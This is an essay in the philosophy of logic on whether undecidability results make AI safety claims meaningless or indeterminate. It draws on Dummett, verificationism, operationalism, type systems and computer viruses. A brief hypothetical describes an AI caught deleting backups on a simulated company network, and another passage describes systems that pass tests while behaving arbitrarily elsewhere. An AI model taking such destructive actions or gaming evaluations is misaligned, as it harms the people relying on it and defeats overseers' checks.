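Hasan's corollary, which leaves out the second half of the statement, is that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant instances above any given complexity. This doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that the output must begin with the word "STOP". An output can begin that way and continue with a million random characters, so compliant instances can be as complex as we like. There are also enough of them to satisfy Hasan's assumption that compliant instances are plentiful. But a verifier can certify each one by reading its first four letters, and T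 can prove P(x) by following the verifier's calculation. T can't prove that the rest of the output is random, but compliance doesn't depend on that.

Some policies do have unprovable instances. If the policy is "the output is a program that never does harm", then ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that program B complies. B is simple, so complexity doesn't explain why the proof is unavailable. Hasan's own examples, such as keeping a minimum stopping distance, can usually be checked by calculation once the input and output are fixed.

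Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that a verifier only has to check the proof. This is a sensible design, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a large-scale example of it. But a program that checks attached proofs is itself a fixed verifier, and if P(x) had no proof in T, the system would have no such proof to attach.

### Why an independent claim of harmlessness is true

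Suppose that "this system never does harm" is independent of PA, or of some even more modest theory that can check finite calculations. Suppose also that a program can recognize harm when it occurs. Then the system is in fact harmless, by the following argument:

1. If the system ever does harm, it does so on a particular input after a particular number of steps.
2. A step-by-step record of that run amounts to a proof that the system does harm, and the theory can check it.
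3. So if the system ever does harm, the theory refutes the claim that it never does.
4. The theory doesn't refute the claim, since the claim is independent of it. Therefore the system never does harm.

The argument works for "never does harm" because that is a Π₁ claim, which a single finite observation would refute if it were false. It fails for "always eventually gives an acceptable answer" because no finite record can show that a run is endless. If that claim were independent of PA, the system might still run forever on some question.

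This argument does not apply to a claim merely because people have failed to prove it. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, but that did not show it was independent of any theory. To use the argument, someone must first show that the theory doesn't refute the claim, which may be as hard as proving the system safe.

In February 1998, Charlie Silver of Smith College put the argument to the philosopher Hartry Field on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, with Goldbach's conjecture as the example. Silver argued that a proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would show it is true, because if it were false, PA could disprove it by checking a counterexample.

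Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, answered that this is correct if and only if "finite" and "natural number" have determinate meanings. If they don't, the conjecture might hold for all the genuine numbers and still lack a determinate truth value.

Simpson (1998), in the same thread, did not see how. A proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would give a uniform proof of all its instances, and that seems to be enough to make it true. Field (1998), in *Simpson's query on my response to Silver*, agreed that such a proof would be good reason to regard the conjecture as determinately true, because proving its independence from PA in a stronger theory that we accept would in effect prove the conjecture in that theory. His reservation was about a conjecture that is independent of PA, whether or not anyone can prove its independence. Even then,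 he argued only that the idea that its truth value might be indeterminate is coherent, and did not endorse it.

### Could "finite" be indeterminate?

The doubt about "finite" comes from *nonstandard models* of arithmetic. We can add to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and those are all true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. So no proof reaches a contradiction, and a standard theorem of logic then guarantees that there is a structure in which all the axioms, and therefore all the theorems of PA, are true. This structure contains the ordinary numbers followed by extra ones, each with infinitely many numbers below it.

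If ZFC is consistent, PA has a nonstandard model in which program B does harm. The harm happens at a step numbered with one of the model's extra numbers, so someone counting B's steps as 1, 2, 3 and so on will never reach it. We would ordinarily say that B runs forever, but if nothing in how people use "finite" excludes this model, it is unclear what makes "B eventually does harm" false.

Field notes that if "finite" is indeterminate, "undecidable" (here meaning independent) may be indeterminate too. This greatly restricts what a critic of the concept "safe" could conclude. A proof is a finite text, so if it is indeterminate which texts are finite, it may also be indeterminate whether a given claim has a proof. In the model where B does harm, ZFC counts as inconsistent, so "B is safe" counts as provable. The argument from independence to harmlessness works inside every model of PA, so if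 a harmlessness claim is determinately independent of PA, it is also determinately true. Field's reservation therefore applies only where independence itself is indeterminate.

A critic who accepts as a determinate fact that PA neither proves nor refutes "this system never does harm" must therefore also accept that there is a fact about whether the system does harm.

In the paper that started the exchange, Field suggested how the physical world could give "finite" a determinate meaning. As Franzen (1998) summarizes it in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, the proposal assumes that there are arbitrarily long finite sequences of events at least a second apart, but no infinite sequence of such events with both a first and a last event. A collection is then finite if and only if its members can be paired with different events in a sequence that has both. If words like "event" and "second"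 are determinate, "finite" is too.

Franzen objects that the assumption itself contains the word "finite". Somebody who doubts whether "finitely many numbers" is determinate will have the same doubt about "finitely many events", even if it's clear what an event is. Field accepts that the argument wouldn't persuade somebody convinced that "finite" is indeterminate. He meant it for people who believe the word is determinate but wonder how it could be, given that its meaning depends on how we use it and that everything we accept about numbers is also true in nonstandard models. The philosophers Jared Warren and Daniel Waxman have since posed a similar puzzle to anyone who thinks arithmetic is determinate.

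Franzen thinks "finitely many" isn't indeterminate at all, and observes that if it were, it wouldn't be indeterminate in the way "bald" is. There is no series of doubtful cases between the numbers that are clearly finite and the first one that clearly isn't. This seems right, and it means that testing borderline cases couldn't reveal the problem. The puzzle is about how a word gets its meaning, and it would arise for "finite" even if nobody had ever disagreed about a case.

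### From "unprovable" to "no fact of the matter"

Some philosophers and mathematicians treat unprovability as evidence that there is no fact to discover. Their best example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that any infinite set of points on a line can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the points on the line. Assuming ZFC is consistent, Gödel showed that ZFC doesn't refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC doesn't prove it. The logician Solomon Feferman wrote in 2000 that the hypothesis is "independent of all remotely plausible axioms", and wondered whether it is a definite problem.

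Feferman did not have the same doubts about ordinary axioms. Clarke-Doane, in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, asks whether anything about the continuum hypothesis justifies treating it differently. Saying that no plausible axiom settles it begs the question, because mathematicians who think it has an answer also think some axiom that settles it is plausible. Counting the experts who accept such axioms makes the matter depend on accidents. For example, the mathematician Matthew Foreman's approach might have won more support if he had had more graduate students.

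Clarke-Doane thinks the best version of the argument appeals to ideal thinkers, who know all of logic, understand the concepts perfectly and pay full attention. If even they could disagree about the continuum hypothesis, perhaps our concepts don't settle it. Since we have no causal contact with sets, nothing else seems able to settle it either.

But this version also casts doubt on axioms that most mathematicians never question. Michael Potter has challenged the axiom of choice, and Edward Nelson rejected induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of one number, also holds of the next. Neither seems to have misunderstood the concepts or made a logical mistake. So if the possibility of such disagreement makes the continuum hypothesis indeterminate, it makes much of mathematics indeterminate too. Clarke-Doane takes this as a reason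 to consider a broad scepticism about mathematical truth, but it could equally be a reason to reject the argument.

Even if the continuum hypothesis is indeterminate, claims about programs are unaffected. Any claim about a program's behavior that can be proved from ZFC together with the hypothesis, or together with its negation, can also be proved from ZFC alone. Disagreement about the hypothesis therefore gives mathematicians no reason to disagree about whether a program ever does harm. Feferman could doubt that the hypothesis has an answer and still be confident that "B never does harm" has one.

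Extending the doubt to programs would require identifying mathematical truth with provability in the strongest theory we accept. Gödel's theorem seems to refute this immediately, because if that theory, M, is consistent, its consistency is a truth that M cannot prove. Field replies that "our fullest mathematical theory" is vague. If M is a good candidate for it, then M with its own Gödel sentence added is also a fairly good candidate, just as a bald man with one more hair is still more or less bald. Franzen finds this startling, because nobody would defend the existence of a largest number by saying that if N is a good candidate, so is N + 1.

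Field's reply removes the immediate contradiction. But it gives no reason to believe that truth and provability coincide, so it doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter about an unprovable claim. Michael Dummett tried to supply such a reason in his arguments about truth and proof.

The busy beaver function is a good test of how plausible the identification is. Its value at n is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes before it stops. For five states, the value is 47,176,870. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, calls the function perfectly well-defined, although any fixed set of axioms proves only finitely many of its values. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value for 215 states, because anyone who knew that value could run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps and find out whether it ever halts. Someone who thinks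 there is no fact about this value must also think there is no fact about whether one of finitely many fully specified machines halts.

### Machines that run for a physically possible time

This indeterminacy cannot arise for a machine with a definite time limit. "B does no harm in its first thousand steps" is a claim about a finite calculation, so PA either proves or refutes it, and it has the same truth value in every model of PA, standard or nonstandard. The same is true for any other limit that we can write down as an ordinary number, though the calculation may be too long to carry out if the limit is very large.

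We can be sure that B would be harmless for ten billion years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second, whether or not ZFC is consistent and without settling what "finite" means. The computer would perform about 3 × 10^35 steps in that time. B tries every text in order of length and uses at least one step on each, so if each character takes eight bits, it could not get past texts of 15 characters. No proof of a contradiction in ZFC is that short.

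"Physically possible time" is vague, but a more generous limit changes little. With 10^100 steps, B would reach texts of about 42 characters, or half a line of print. Mathematicians have used the axioms of ZFC in far longer proofs without finding a contradiction.

An AI system that calls other programs and reacts to its surroundings is much harder to predict than B, and it may have too many possible inputs to check them all. These difficulties limit what we can calculate, but for one exact definition of harm, one input and one time limit, there is still a definite answer to whether the system causes harm.

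The question could return only if machines could keep running and adding memory forever. Field thinks that "finite" is determinate, and so is "this machine eventually does harm", if time has no end and no infinite series of one-second steps fits between two moments. Franzen thinks that the claim about harm is determinate even without this physical assumption. Clarke-Doane's argument has less force here, because it depends on our having no causal contact with numbers and sets, and we do have causal contact with machines and the harm they do.

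## Theories on which meaning depends on checking

Some philosophers argue that a sentence gets its meaning from the ways in which people could check it. They think most people assume too much in believing that a machine either will or won't do harm some day, whatever anyone finds out about it. If they are right, a theorem about what programs can check may also be about what "safe" means.

### Verificationism

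The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted a rule for telling meaningful claims from meaningless ones. Moritz Schlick, who led the group, held that the meaning of a sentence is the method of its verification. On this view, someone who can't say what experience would verify a sentence has said nothing with it. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) brought the doctrine to English readers. Ayer hoped to end philosophical disputes, which he considered mostly "as unwarranted as they are unfruitful".

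Verificationists made an exception for mathematics, which they didn't regard as describing the world. Whether an abstract program ever does harm is a mathematical question, so it was exempt. In a 1934 book that took account of Gödel's theorem, Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, defined mathematical truth so that every mathematical sentence is either true or false, even though no procedure settles them all. The demand for verification therefore concerns physical systems, such as a hospital's chatbot.

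EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer* attributes to the Vienna Circle the strict form of the theory, on which a sentence is meaningful only if experience could conclusively establish it. "This chatbot will never do harm" fails this test because it is a Π₁ claim, and no finite record of good behaviour covers the days still to come. But "arsenic is poisonous" and every law of physics fail for the same reason. Schlick accepted this and suggested that laws of nature are rules for making predictions rather than statements. On that view, the claim about the chatbot would become advice to expect no harm each day.

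The strict test has the strange result that a meaningful sentence can have a meaningless denial. "The chatbot will do harm some day" passes, since one harmful act would establish it, but its denial, "The chatbot will never do harm", fails. Requiring conclusive refutation instead reverses the problem, since only the denial then passes. "Every question eventually gets an acceptable answer" fails both tests, since neither a long delay nor a run of good answers settles it.

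Ayer settled for a weaker test, which requires only that experience be able to make the sentence probable. According to EBSCO, he reasoned that no evidence about the world is fully conclusive, so the strict test would make every empirical statement meaningless. The chatbot claim easily passes the weaker test, because months without harm count a little in its favour and one poisoned patient would count heavily against it.

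The weaker test turned out to be hard to state exactly. Ayer's first version required that the sentence, together with some other premises, imply an observation that those premises don't imply alone. Isaiah Berlin objected that any sentence passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this wall is white" together imply that the wall is white, which the premise alone doesn't imply. Ayer published a more complicated version in 1946, but the logician Alonzo Church proved in 1949 that almost any sentence passes that one too.

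In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Carnap gave up conclusive verification for universal claims and spoke instead of evidence that gradually confirms them. He also called a sentence testable if people know how to produce the relevant observations, and merely confirmable if they know what would support it but perhaps not how to bring that about.

Carnap later tried to calculate degrees of confirmation. In the simplest case, after s runs, all harmless, his preferred formula gives a probability of (s + 1)/(s + N + 1) that the next N runs will all be harmless. After 1,000 harmless runs, this is 99.9% for the next run, about 50% for the next 1,000 and about 0.1% for the next million. For an endless series of runs it is zero, however many harmless runs have been observed. Carnap concluded that people rely on a law holding in the next instance and seldom on its holding in every instance, and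 he proposed measuring confidence in a law by the probability that it holds in the next instance. (Jaakko Hintikka later built systems in which universal claims can have a probability above zero.) On Carnap's account, "never does harm" has a meaning even if its probability is zero, because people know what would count against it.

Verificationists stopped requiring conclusive verification because of universal claims, not because of undecidability. "Never does harm" can't be conclusively verified because it covers an endless future, and the same is true of "this lamp will never flicker", which doesn't involve a program. Verificationists also applied their test to each sentence separately, asking whether some evidence could bear on it. Undecidability rules out a single program that settles "never does harm" for every system, but evidence could still bear on the claim for each system. So even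 a reader who accepts verificationism can't conclude from Rice's theorem that "safe" is meaningless.

### Dummett's argument from understanding

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, rebuilt the link between meaning and checking in a series of papers that began with "Truth" in 1959. He started from what it is to understand a sentence. His target was realism, which in this debate means the view that sentences are true or false whether or not anyone could ever find out. Bernhard Weiss's 2002 book on Dummett gives one version of the argument in the chapter *The challenge for realism*, and Shahmir and HosseinKhani (2018), in *The Manifestation Challenge*, give another. Put together, they come to this:

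1. People understand many sentences that they have no guaranteed way of settling.
2. Whatever a person understands by a sentence must be able to show itself fully in how that person uses it.
3. Suppose that understanding a sentence meant knowing a condition that could hold without anyone being able to recognize it. Nothing in the use of the sentence could show that knowledge.
4. So understanding these sentences must consist in something people can show, namely the ability to recognize what would establish them.

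The second premise rests on the fact that people teach and share languages. If part of a word's meaning never showed in anyone's behaviour, two speakers could understand it differently all their lives without the difference affecting their conversations, and no child could learn that part.

A sentence that causes no difficulty helps show the force of the third premise. *Misconstruals Made Manifest* (Wright, 1989) uses "this is salty". A person shows that they grasp what makes it true by tasting things and saying which are salty. Similarly, someone can show that they understand "this program stops within ten steps" by running programs and counting the steps.

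A competent speaker also shows an understanding of "this program never does harm" in several ways, such as withdrawing the claim after a harmful act, inferring from it that tomorrow's run will be harmless, and accepting a proof of it. But each of these is a response to something that people can recognize. None of them seems to show that the speaker grasps what it would be for the claim to be true even though nobody could ever tell.

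### What Dummett means by "undecidable"

Dummett calls the sentences in the first premise "undecidable", which misleads readers who know the word from computability theory. Shahmir and HosseinKhani quote his definition of "decidable", which applies to a sentence if a speaker has an effective procedure that, in a finite time, puts the speaker in a position to recognize whether its truth condition is satisfied. Their example of a sentence without such a procedure is "Cyrus the Great smiled before his death", supposing that Cyrus died alone. *Open* is a less confusing word for such sentences.

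Weiss's appendix *Decidability* distinguishes Dummett's notion from both decidability and independence as logicians understand them. Dummett's notion concerns what people are in a position to guarantee, so a sentence stops being open as soon as somebody proves it, however ingenious the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power, was open until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in September 1994, although no fact about numbers changed then. Similarly, the predicate "ever halts" is undecidable in the computability theorist's sense, but the sentence "this program halts" isn't open if we have watched the program stop.

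The two notions are still connected, and the connection is the best reason to think that undecidability bears on content. Because "never does harm" is undecidable, people will never have a method that settles every claim of the form "program p never does harm", given the usual assumption (Church's thesis) that a program can carry out any method that people can follow step by step. Some of these claims will stay open however many reliable methods people collect. Dummett's argument depends on there being open claims, so it would not apply here if one method could settle them all.

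But the theorem doesn't identify any particular claim that will stay open forever, or show whether the claim about the hospital's chatbot is one.

### Replies to Dummett

John McDowell replied in 1981 that the demand in the second premise is easy to meet. Shahmir and HosseinKhani illustrate his reply with "John was brave", said of a dead man about whose courage no evidence survives. An English speaker can use this sentence to assert that John was brave, and the sentence is, trivially, true exactly when John was brave. So the speaker openly displays knowledge of the sentence's truth condition by asserting it, whether or not anybody could find out that the condition held. By the same reasoning, an engineer who says "this system will never do harm", and is understood, has shown a grasp of what would make the sentence true.

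Wright accepts the triviality but denies that it helps. We can describe the engineer's abilities as "knowing the truth condition", but this doesn't show that the engineer conceives of that condition as something that could hold undetectably. The same abilities would fit a notion of truth limited to what people could recognize. Wright thinks McDowell tacitly treats "we have no method for settling this" as if it meant "this could be true without our being able to tell".

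Shahmir and HosseinKhani defend McDowell. They think Wright asks too much of ordinary speakers, who know how to use "John was brave" and needn't have any opinion on whether a statement can be true even if no evidence for it could be found. This is reasonable as a remark about speakers, but Wright had already said that he wasn't asking anyone to profess realism. He wants to know what in people's practice is best explained by crediting them with a realist notion of truth. He also admits he has "no general, conclusive proof" that nothing in their practice is best explained that way.

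One candidate is how people build sentences out of parts. Štěpánek, in *Dummettʼs Anti-Realism about Mathematical Statements*, points out that anyone can show an understanding of "every even number between 2 and 100 is the sum of two primes" by checking the cases. Someone who also understands what it is to go on without end then understands Goldbach's conjecture. Similarly, an engineer who can tell whether a system does harm within n steps only has to add "for every n" to understand the claim that it never does harm. Anti-realists, as Dummett's side call themselves, have an effective answer to this, although Štěpánek thinks they don't. The dispute is about what "every" contributes when the cases never run out. A realist takes it to describe an endless series of facts, while Dummett takes it to mean that there is a method that would deliver a proof for any n anyone picked. Checking the first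 hundred cases shows a grasp of the cases, but it is compatible with both accounts.

The way people reason is a better candidate. A programmer may argue, "Either this loop ends or it doesn't. If it ends, the file gets saved. If it doesn't, the watchdog restarts the machine. So we lose nothing." The programmer doesn't know whether the loop ends but treats the two alternatives as exhaustive. That looks like a public display of the understanding that Dummett couldn't find. Dummett would answer that people shouldn't reason this way about open sentences. According to *Dummett and Revisionism* (Wright, 1981), a recurrent idea in Dummett's writings is that giving up realism about a kind of statement means giving up classical logic for it.

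But Dummett asks for evidence in people's practice and then rejects the part of the practice that supplies it, which is awkward. According to Wright, Dummett can do this consistently only if people must show that they understand a sentence in simpler uses of it, before anyone uses it in arguments like the programmer's. Wright doubts that this requirement can be justified, and it seems to be the weakest part of Dummett's case. Nobody has given a strong reason why reasoning by cases should count for less than running a program and watching it.

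Other critics attack a principle that Dummett's conclusion seems to imply, that every truth could be known by people. Frederic Fitch published a short argument against it in 1963, based on an idea from an anonymous referee who turned out to be Church. Suppose that some system is harmless and nobody ever knows it. Then the sentence "This system is harmless, and nobody ever knows that it is" is true. If every truth could be known, somebody could know this one. That person would know that the system is harmless, which would make the second half of the sentence false, and nobody can know something false. So if every truth could be known, then for every harmless system, somebody at some time knows that it is harmless. That is hard to believe of the millions of small programs that nobody has ever examined.

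The same sentence is a problem for the idea that understanding a sentence is the ability to recognize a proof of it, because we understand this one even though nobody could ever recognize a proof of it. Some anti-realists reply by limiting their principle to sentences that people can know without contradiction. Their critics find the limit arbitrary, but the principle still covers "this system is harmless", since knowing that involves no contradiction. Fitch's argument is therefore stronger as a refutation of the general theory than as a defense of a realist view of safety claims.

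Dubucs and Marion (2002), in *Radical anti-realism and substructural logics*, argue that Dummett requires too little. A realist can agree that every truth is recognizable and add that the one who recognizes it may be a being far more capable than we are, who might survey all the steps of an endless run. To exclude this reply, Dummett has to say "recognizable by us". Dubucs and Marion think that he must then also require that people be able to produce a proof in practice, and not only recognize it when someone presents it, since a proof too long for anybody to write is as far out of reach as an endless run.

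On their stricter view, meaning depends on what people can actually check, so "this system does no harm in its first 10^100 steps" may be no more meaningful than "this system never does harm". Yet a simple calculation settles the first claim in principle, and Dummett counts it as decidable. If the stricter view is right, the undecidability theorems would therefore have little to do with meaning, because the boundary between decidable and undecidable problems isn't the one that matters.

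### If Dummett is right about "this system will never do harm"

Even if Dummett's argument works, the sentence "this system will never do harm" still has meaning. In a passage that Štěpánek quotes, Dummett says that grasping a mathematical statement "consists in a capacity to recognize a proof of it". Engineers can recognize a proof that a program never does harm, so by this standard they understand the claim.

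One of Dummett's examples, "A city will never be built on this spot," is close to this case. Štěpánek thinks it a poor choice because people could refute it in the ordinary way, by building a city. They could, and safety claims are also easy to refute if the system misbehaves. But the argument concerns what happens if the spot stays empty or the system stays harmless, when nobody could ever establish the claim.

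People lose the right to assume that the sentence is either true or false, a principle called *bivalence*. In *What is anti-realism?*, Weiss notes that they may still explain meaning through conditions for truth, provided that people can recognize truth. Not assuming bivalence is different from denying it. In a mailing-list post, *truth, meaning, undecidability*, Tennant (1997) explains why an anti-realist can't say that a meaningful sentence is neither true nor false. If the sentence isn't true, it is false, which contradicts the claim that it isn't false. So nobody can cite Dummett to show that there is no fact of the matter about whether a system is safe.

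Tennant sorts the possible positions by two questions. Applied to a safety claim, they look like this:

| Position | Is every meaningful claim true or false? | Can every truth be known? | "This system will never do harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox realism | Accepts | Doesn't accept | Is true or false, perhaps without anyone being able to find out which |
| Gödelian optimism | Accepts | Accepts | Is true or false, and people could in principle find out which |
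| Moderate anti-realism | Doesn't accept | Accepts | If true, is something people could in principle know |
| M-realism (McDowell) | Doesn't accept | Doesn't accept | May be true without anyone being able to know it, but nobody may assume it is true or false |

Tennant defends moderate anti-realism but rejects the idea that a sentence must be meaningless if nobody could ever settle whether it is true. He argues that a proof that nobody could settle it would have to rely on what the sentence claims, and therefore on its meaning. It would be peculiar to reason from what the sentence claims "and only then to conclude to its meaninglessness". If the sentence were meaningless, competent speakers could say so at the start. The proofs that "safe" is undecidable also rely on the word's meaning.

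Dummett took his alternative logic from the *intuitionists*, a school of mathematicians who explain every logical word through proofs. On their account, a proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B, together with the information which it is. A proof of "for every p" is a method that works for any p. Now consider this sentence:

- Every program either never does harm or does harm at some point.

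To a realist, it is trivially true that every program either never does harm or sometimes does. Intuitionists take this sentence to mean that we have a method for telling, for any program, which of the two is the case. By Church's thesis, the method would be a program that decides "never does harm". No such program exists, because "never does harm" is undecidable, so an intuitionist who accepts Church's thesis has to reject the sentence.

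No result connects undecidability to meaning more closely than this one. It refutes the general claim that every program is either harmless or harmful, but it doesn't produce a program that is neither, which would be a contradiction for an intuitionist too. The result depends on a change in the meanings of "every" and "or", while what "never does harm" requires of any program stays the same.

The change would be noticeable in practice. Realists say that, for any single system, either a program that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct. An intuitionist won't say this until somebody knows which. Or suppose that an auditor derives a contradiction from the assumption that a system never does harm, without finding a harmful input. A realist concludes that a harmful input exists, and that a patient search will turn it up. Most intuitionists wouldn't conclude this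 until the auditor's proof also showed how far to search. (A Russian school of constructive mathematicians, led by A. A. Markov, accepts the realist's inference here.)

The discussion so far concerns abstract programs, where a proof is permanent. For a physical machine, people have only evidence that later evidence can overturn. *The Philosophical Basis of What?* (2010) argues that in such cases Dummett's reasoning undermines a different law, which says that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Without that law, a system could be both safe and unsafe, a result few engineers would welcome.

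An anti-realist can avoid this by counting a claim as true only if some evidence for it would survive all further investigation, a notion that Wright calls *superassertibility*. But nobody can ever recognize that their evidence will survive all further investigation. Truth then depends on a condition that people may be unable to recognize, which is the kind of condition Dummett's third premise was supposed to rule out.

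### "Safe" as "passes these tests"

A more direct way to tie "safe" to checking is to define it by a test. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something similar for the concepts of physics after working at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke and he had to invent new ways of measuring. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that a concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". For Bridgman, length is what we get by laying a rod along an object and counting how many times it fits. PhilPapers describes this view, *operationalism*, as a relative of verificationism that applies to single words instead of sentences.

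An operationalist about AI would say that "safe" means passing a certain set of tests. The tests always finish, so whether a system is "safe" is always decidable, and anyone can look up what the word means. Bridgman applied the same reasoning to Newton's absolute time, which was supposed to flow regardless of anything external. He called it meaningless because no operation measures it, and physics has done well without it. Perhaps "harmless on every possible input" is also meaningless, and AI research can do without it.

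The comparison fails on one point. Nobody can describe an operation that would measure absolute time, even for a single event, but we know how to check a system's behavior on any untried input, by giving it the input and watching. Untried inputs are the ones that worry people, and people could hardly worry about them if "safe" had no meaning there. This counts against Bridgman's claim that concepts are "undefined and meaningless in regions as yet untouched by experiment".

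Two laboratories could examine the same system in different ways. One asks it 5,000 questions and calls it safe. The other gives it 200 tasks on a simulated company network, catches it deleting backups and calls it unsafe. For Bridgman, different operations mean different concepts, and "strictly there should be a separate name" for each. The first laboratory has found that the system is safe₁, and the second that it isn't safe₂. Both are right, and they don't disagree, because they are applying different concepts.

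This diagnosis is sometimes helpful, because the laboratories may discover that one of them cared only about conversation. But if a hospital asks both whether to install the system, they will give opposite advice, and each will try to show that the other's test missed something. That dispute makes sense only if both tests are meant to find out the same thing.

Bridgman allowed one name for several operations where their results agree, as measurements with rods and light beams do for ordinary lengths. But he thought of this as a convenience, and the two laboratories' results don't agree.

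The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) collects further objections. Donald Gillies observed that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. Nobody could then ask whether the 5,000 questions are a good test of safety. If a laboratory deleted the 500 hardest questions, it would be using a new concept, and nobody could sensibly complain that the new test was worse. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly. Each revision of a test would create a new concept of "safe", and last year's results would have no bearing on this year's question.

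Bridgman later said that his claim about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He also came to count pencil-and-paper calculations as operations. On this broader view, proving that a program never does harm is also an operation, so operationalism no longer limits the meaning of "safe" to finite tests.

Agarwal rejects test-based definitions in a remark on one of the trilemma's assumptions. Agarwal argues that an alignment standard that people could certify from finitely many observations "reduces alignment to test-passing". People could then certify systems that behave well on the test and arbitrarily elsewhere, which defeats the purpose of a guarantee. Agarwal excludes such definitions from the theorems, so the theorems don't refute an operationalist, who means something else by "aligned". Both agree that passing a test and behaving well everywhere are different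 concepts, but they disagree about whether the latter concept is worth having.

The remark, like Agarwal's statistical argument, holds only for a laboratory that can't read the code. Someone who can see from the code that a program only ever outputs the word "hello" can certify its behaviour on infinitely many inputs without testing any of them, and without reducing alignment to anything else.

Many scientists use operational definitions in a looser way that avoids these problems. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last meal, without denying that hunger is a feeling. According to the encyclopedia, Uljana Feest holds that such definitions are partial and provisional statements of what scientists take as evidence for the thing they are studying. A pass rate can likewise serve as evidence of safety. The laboratory can then discover that a dangerous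 system passes the test and improve it, which it could not do if "safe" meant only passing.

### Meaning as a procedure that may never finish

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposed in 1994 that the meaning of a sentence is a procedure. He built on Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from its *sense*, the way it picks that thing out. For example, "2 + 2" and "8 − 4" refer to the same number but differ in sense. Frege held that a sentence refers to its truth value, true or false. Moschovakis identifies the sentence's sense with the algorithm that computes that value.

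Like a verificationist, Moschovakis ties a sentence's meaning closely to checking, but he doesn't require the checking algorithm to finish. To check "This sentence is false", we must work out whether it is false, which requires first working out whether it is false, and so on forever. We understand the procedure well enough to see that it never ends, so the sentence has a sense even though the procedure never gives it a truth value.

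The obvious algorithm for evaluating "this system never does harm" searches for a harmful run and returns "false" if it finds one. On a harmless system, an ordinary computer would search forever. Moschovakis uses "algorithm" more broadly than computer scientists do, and lets an algorithm examine every number in what counts as one step, which no machine can do. With that step allowed, the procedure returns "true" for a harmless system, so the sentence has a truth value whenever "does harm" is precisely defined. The liar sentence still has no truth value, because evaluating it always requires evaluating it first.

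A theory can identify meaning with a method of checking and still give "never does harm" a full meaning, even though no program can carry out that method for every system. On such a theory, undecidability means that some sentences express algorithms that no computer can run.

One difficulty with the proposal is that people can use different procedures and still mean the same thing. If one inspector tries short inputs first and another tries long ones first, they use different algorithms, but nobody would say that they mean different things by "never does harm". Moschovakis counts some differences between algorithms as irrelevant to sense, but a plausible theory would have to ignore a great many. The two inspectors mean the same thing because both are looking for a harmful act on some input. Both procedures require the inspector to check whether the system has just done harm, which the inspector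 can't do without knowing what counts as harm.

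## How programmers work with properties no program can check in general

Programmers have worked for decades with properties that no program can check in general, such as being free of type errors or being a computer virus. If a proof of undecidability damaged the meaning of a concept, the damage should be visible in computing.

### Type safety

A type is a kind of data, such as numbers or text. A program makes a *type error* when it applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as by adding a number to a piece of text. *Type Safety*, a textbook chapter on programming languages, explains informally that in a safe language these errors cannot occur while a program runs.

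Whether a program ever commits a type error is undecidable. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, a program can simulate p on x and then compute 3 + 'x', so that it commits a type error exactly when p halts on x. (Errors inside the simulation don't count.)

Many languages therefore check a narrower property, which is whether the program is *well-typed*. A type checker works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts. For example, the sum of two numbers is a number, and an if-expression has a type only if both of its branches have the same type. The checker rejects any program to which these rules assign no type, including this one:

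```
(if True then 2 else 'x') + 3
```

When this program runs, it takes the 2, adds 3 and returns 5, and never uses the 'x'. But a checker with these rules rejects it because one branch is a number and the other is text. The checker compares the branches' types without working out which branch will run.

A designer could add a rule that ignores the second branch whenever the condition is the word "True". The checker would then accept this program but still reject `(if 1 < 2 then 2 else 'x') + 3`. More rules would let it accept more programs, but a sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some error-free programs, since otherwise it would decide an undecidable property.

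PS Tübingen's *Type Systems*, a set of lecture notes, has a very similar example and says that the checker "unfairly" rejects it. This complaint makes sense only if "commits no type error" and "is well-typed" mean different things. If they meant the same, it would be a contradiction to say that the checker had rejected an error-free program, yet anyone can confirm that it did by running the program. A verificationist might reply that running the program is also a way of checking it. That is true, so the example shows only that the original concept goes beyond the check programmers use every day, not that meaning is independent of every method of checking.

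Li, Pull and Ramsay (2025) make the same distinction in *A Complementary Approach to Incorrectness Typing*, noting that a rejected program may contain an error or may just be too hard for the type system to analyse. Their system can prove that a program never goes wrong, and it can also prove that a program never returns a value, meaning that it either goes wrong or runs forever. If the system proves only true claims, there must be programs about which it can prove neither. One example, much like the program g in the proof of Gödel's theorem, searches for both proofs about itself and does whatever the first one it finds rules out.

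### Computer viruses

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect others by changing them to include a "possibly evolved copy" of itself. Cohen proves that no program can always correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. The proof uses a program that runs the proposed detector on its own text and infects another program only if the detector does not classify that text as a virus.

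People kept using the concept of a virus, and Cohen had already shown why they needed it. In five test attacks on a Unix system, a virus gave the attacker full control within an hour each time. We can also use the definition to classify surprising cases clearly, without a general detector. A program is a virus, although a useful one, if it asks for permission, compresses other programs and attaches itself to them so that it can decompress them later. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is also a virus.

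The phrase "possibly evolved copy" has borderline cases because it doesn't specify how much a copy can change and still be a copy. But Cohen's proof, like the containment proof, needs only clear cases.

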